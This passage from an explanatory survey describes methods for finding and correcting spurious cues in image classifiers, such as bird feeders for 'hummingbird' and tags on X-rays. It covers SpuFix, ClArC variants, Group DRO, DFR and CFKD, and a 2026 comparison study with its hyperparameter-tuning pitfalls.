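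$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

For each class, the program takes the 128 directions with the most variation. For each direction, it starts with a plain grey image and changes the pixels to increase $\alpha_l$. It keeps the ten directions whose synthetic images the network assigns to the class most confidently. The ResNet-50 was adversarially robust, meaning it had been trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. With an ordinary network, the synthetic images would have looked like noise.

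A machine learning researcher then looked at each direction's synthetic image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and Grad-CAM maps for all six. The researcher labeled a direction spurious if the images consistently showed something other than the object and the maps mostly highlighted that thing. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

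The feeder was one of them, clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. The researchers then searched the web for photographs that showed a spurious feature without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders "hummingbird", even some that showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. This check makes the audit much more convincing because it uses real photographs rather than the synthetic images or the maps.

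The same decomposition offers a simple correction, SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious direction's contribution whenever it is positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \text{spurious}} \max\big(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\big)$$

If a photograph of an empty feeder has a hummingbird logit of 6 and the feeder contributes 5 of that, the corrected logit is 1. Neuhaus and colleagues also transfer the correction to other classifiers by finding the direction in each that varies most closely with the original one. They report that the correction reduces reliance on the spurious features with almost no loss of accuracy.

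The audit assumes that the cue appears in the training images, that the cue alone is enough for the network to predict the class, and that a person will recognise it as foreign to the object. Most people can tell that a feeder is not part of a hummingbird, but X-rays would need a radiologist.

### Asking with captions

In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) test a CNN with written captions by using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell handwritten fives from eights, using only red fives and green eights. They then replaced 3,840 feature maps in CLIP's image encoder with the most similar maps from the ResNet, adjusted to the same size and scale. Finally, they measured how closely the altered CLIP matched each digit with captions about its shape and with captions about its colour.

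The colour captions beat the shape captions, correctly identifying colour as the shortcut. The order reversed after the researchers retrained the ResNet on grey digits. Colour and shape would have been hard to separate with a saliency map.

However, someone must write the suspected cue into a caption, so the method can only check for cues that people already suspect. It also transfers only 16.9% of the ResNet's feature maps, chosen for their similarity to CLIP's rather than their effect on the classification, so a cue that CLIP represents poorly could be left behind. Koller and colleagues report only one test, on coloured digits, which is an easy one in this respect.

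### Learning from the network's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to finding hidden cues without suspecting them first. Its method discovers concepts by factorising a layer's responses, as CRAFT does, and then examines how the network's mistakes could be corrected.

In the Waterbirds dataset, where the background usually matches the bird, a network that relies on the background may misclassify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. The method computes the small change in the layer's responses that would best correct this mistake, and checks which concepts the change switches on or off. The change tends to switch "sea" on for this waterbird, and off for a landbird misclassified as a waterbird because it was flying over the sea. Concepts for the bird itself should change less consistently.

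Each concept's score is the average of two rates:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false alarm}}\big)$$

$E_{\text{missed}}$ is the net share of missed images in which the correction switches the concept on, and $E_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the net share of false alarms in which it switches the concept off. If the correction switches "sea" on in 14 of 20 missed waterbird images and off in 8 of 10 false alarms, with no changes the other way, the concept's score is the average, (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as spurious.

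To test the result, they removed these concepts from the network's responses without retraining it. The table compares the accuracy for the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random concepts.

| Dataset and network | Original | Spurious concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
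| Blond hair (CelebA), ResNet-50 | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is strong, but the comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is inconclusive because the results with random concepts varied so much between runs (a standard error of 17.9 points). Gender was the known spurious cue in CelebA, but the discovered concepts correlated with it only weakly and seemed to concern the shape and length of the hair. This may be because gender shows in many parts of a face, while the method builds its concepts from small patches.

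The method needs correct class labels, an auditing set that contains the cue, and enough mistakes to learn from. If a tag matched the diagnosis perfectly in that set, a network that used it would make no mistakes for the method to score. Mistakes can also have causes other than spurious cues. If reeds half hide a waterbird, the correction may well activate the concept "beak", and enough such photographs would make a legitimate feature look spurious.

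### Concept circuits in vision transformers

The most automatic search so far works only on vision transformers. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of each layer's computation using a small number of active concepts. The transcoder's weights show how strongly each concept feeds into later ones, and these connections form a network called a circuit.

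The method flags a concept as spurious if the concept is strongly connected to a class but rarely appears with that class in images from three large datasets. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". The audit by Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both.

Rarity is a risky criterion for an audit because a tag on almost every available pneumonia X-ray would be common and have a strong connection, so the method would class it as a genuine cause. The criterion works for the feeder because the combined datasets contain many images of hummingbirds without feeders. A person still has to look at images to learn what each concept means, and Chen and colleagues note that their circuits do not fully capture cause and effect.

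They also tried removing background concepts from a CLIP transformer. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell only from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. However, they found those concepts by comparing training images with water backgrounds to those with land backgrounds, so they already knew which cue to look for.

### Four ways to remove a cue

Once developers know the cue, the simplest remedy is to collect images without it and retrain. Delzer and Bender describe several other options in their reproducibility study for cases where developers can't collect such images.

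**Penalising attributions.** If a person marks the region $F$ of each image that should not matter, training can minimise the usual error plus a penalty on attributions there:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \lambda \sum_{i \in F} A_i^2$$

Here $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cue must have its own region, so the penalty doesn't work for brightness or a colour cast. If the attributions are gradients, a network could also avoid the penalty while still using the cue, by responding to the tag so strongly that its effect levels off and the gradient falls to zero.

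**Changing a direction.** Class artifact compensation (ClArC) represents the cue by a CAV, $v$, of length 1. The projective version, P-ClArC, moves every image's responses $a$ along $v$ until they match the average response without the cue, $z$:

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)$$

The skin-cancer classifier from the discussion of misleading CAVs had one unit for irregular patches and one for rulers. Their average responses were (0.6, 1) for images with a ruler and (0.2, 0) for images without one. Projection with the correct direction, (0, 1), turns (0.6, 1) into (0.6, 0), which removes the ruler and keeps the evidence of melanoma. If the CAV is the difference of means, projection gives (0.2, 0), which also removes most of that evidence.

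P-ClArC also removes the direction for every class, even those for which it is useful. RR-ClArC retrains the network instead of editing its responses. The training adds a penalty on the square of the logit's derivative along $v$, the derivative that TCAV uses. Developers can apply this penalty to selected classes.

**Reweighting groups.** Reweighting methods divide the training images into groups by class and cue, as in the table of X-rays with and without a tag. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to the groups on which the network does worst. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. This assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives the cue too much weight.

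Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each training image until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether the true class has changed too. If the edit added a tag to a healthy patient's X-ray and the network now predicts pneumonia, the teacher will say that the patient is still healthy. The edited X-ray is then added to the training set with the label "healthy", as an example of a tag without pneumonia. The method can work even if the original training set had no such examples, and nobody has to label the cue in advance.

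### Which corrections worked best?

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods on ResNet-18 networks, under conditions meant to resemble medical research. Each dataset had only 800 training and 200 validation images, except for one of ovarian follicles. In the symmetric versions of the datasets, the cue matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, the cue was evenly spread in one class and almost constant in the other.

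The table shows test accuracy averaged over the four groups. The methods that need group labels had the correct ones. The last row averages all nine experiments, including three not listed.

| Task and cue | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
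| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Breast cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (symmetric) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| **Average of all nine** | **64.7** | **68.8** | **71.3** | **75.2** | **78.9** | **84.1** |

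CFKD came first in six of the nine experiments and second in two. It did not help with the asymmetric tissue images, and the researchers could not work out why, because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic takes an expert. For the watermark, CFKD raised accuracy in the worst group from 7.3% to 51.2%, but the network still got about half of those faces wrong.

The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher was a second network rather than a person, and that network was trained on balanced data in which the cue did not predict the class. None of the other methods had this information, and a real developer who had balanced data could simply train on it. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. DFR was at a disadvantage because its designers recommend using images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, often just eight per group. The network usually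 classified all of these correctly already, so there was little left to learn from them.

### When the group labels come from saliency maps

Every method in the study except CFKD needs labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar saliency maps. For background brightness, the labels were almost perfect. For the watermark, SpRAy placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. For gender, it produced no usable labels.

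Even these results took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. The researchers drew most of the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps, after trying many layers and settings. They already knew what the cue was, but a developer who didn't would have had no way to tell a good grouping from a bad one.

In some of its failures, SpRAy grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and faces by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that the researchers had not planned. Finding them is useful for discovery but does not help label the intended cue.

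Poor labels could make the model less accurate. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised the average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with the labels from SpRAy.

### Two examples are too few to tune on

P-ClArC did better on the follicles with SpRAy's faulty labels than with the correct ones (78.3% versus 76.6%). Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to chance in their choice of settings for each method.

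Developers normally try many settings and keep the one that does best on the validation images. Overall accuracy doesn't work for this, because in the brightness experiment the uncorrected network was right on 97.5% of the validation images but only 51.1% of the balanced test images. The researchers therefore used the average accuracy over the four groups. But outside the follicle dataset, the rarest groups had only two validation images each, so one lucky guess in one of those groups raised the average by 12.5 percentage points.

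When many settings are tried, one is likely to look good by chance. If a network trained with a given setting classifies 30% of a rare group correctly, it has a 9% chance of getting both of the group's validation images right. With 50 such settings and independent results, the chance that at least one gets both right is about 99%. That setting would look perfect for the group even though the network misclassifies most of the group's images.

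In the experiments, the settings chosen on the validation images were not always the best ones for the test images. For blond hair, in the asymmetric version, P-ClArC did best at the first layer on the validation images but at the sixth on the test images. On the follicles, where the groups were larger but still small, choosing the other type of CAV would have raised P-ClArC's test accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%. RR-ClArC was affected most, because it has more settings to choose and is sensitive to small changes in them. Group DRO, with only one main setting to tune, gave steadier but smaller improvements.

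CFKD needs no rare validation images because it measures how often the teacher agrees that an edit has changed the true class. For the other methods, a few dozen more images that break the link between cue and class might help more than a better algorithm, but a developer must already know the cue to collect them.
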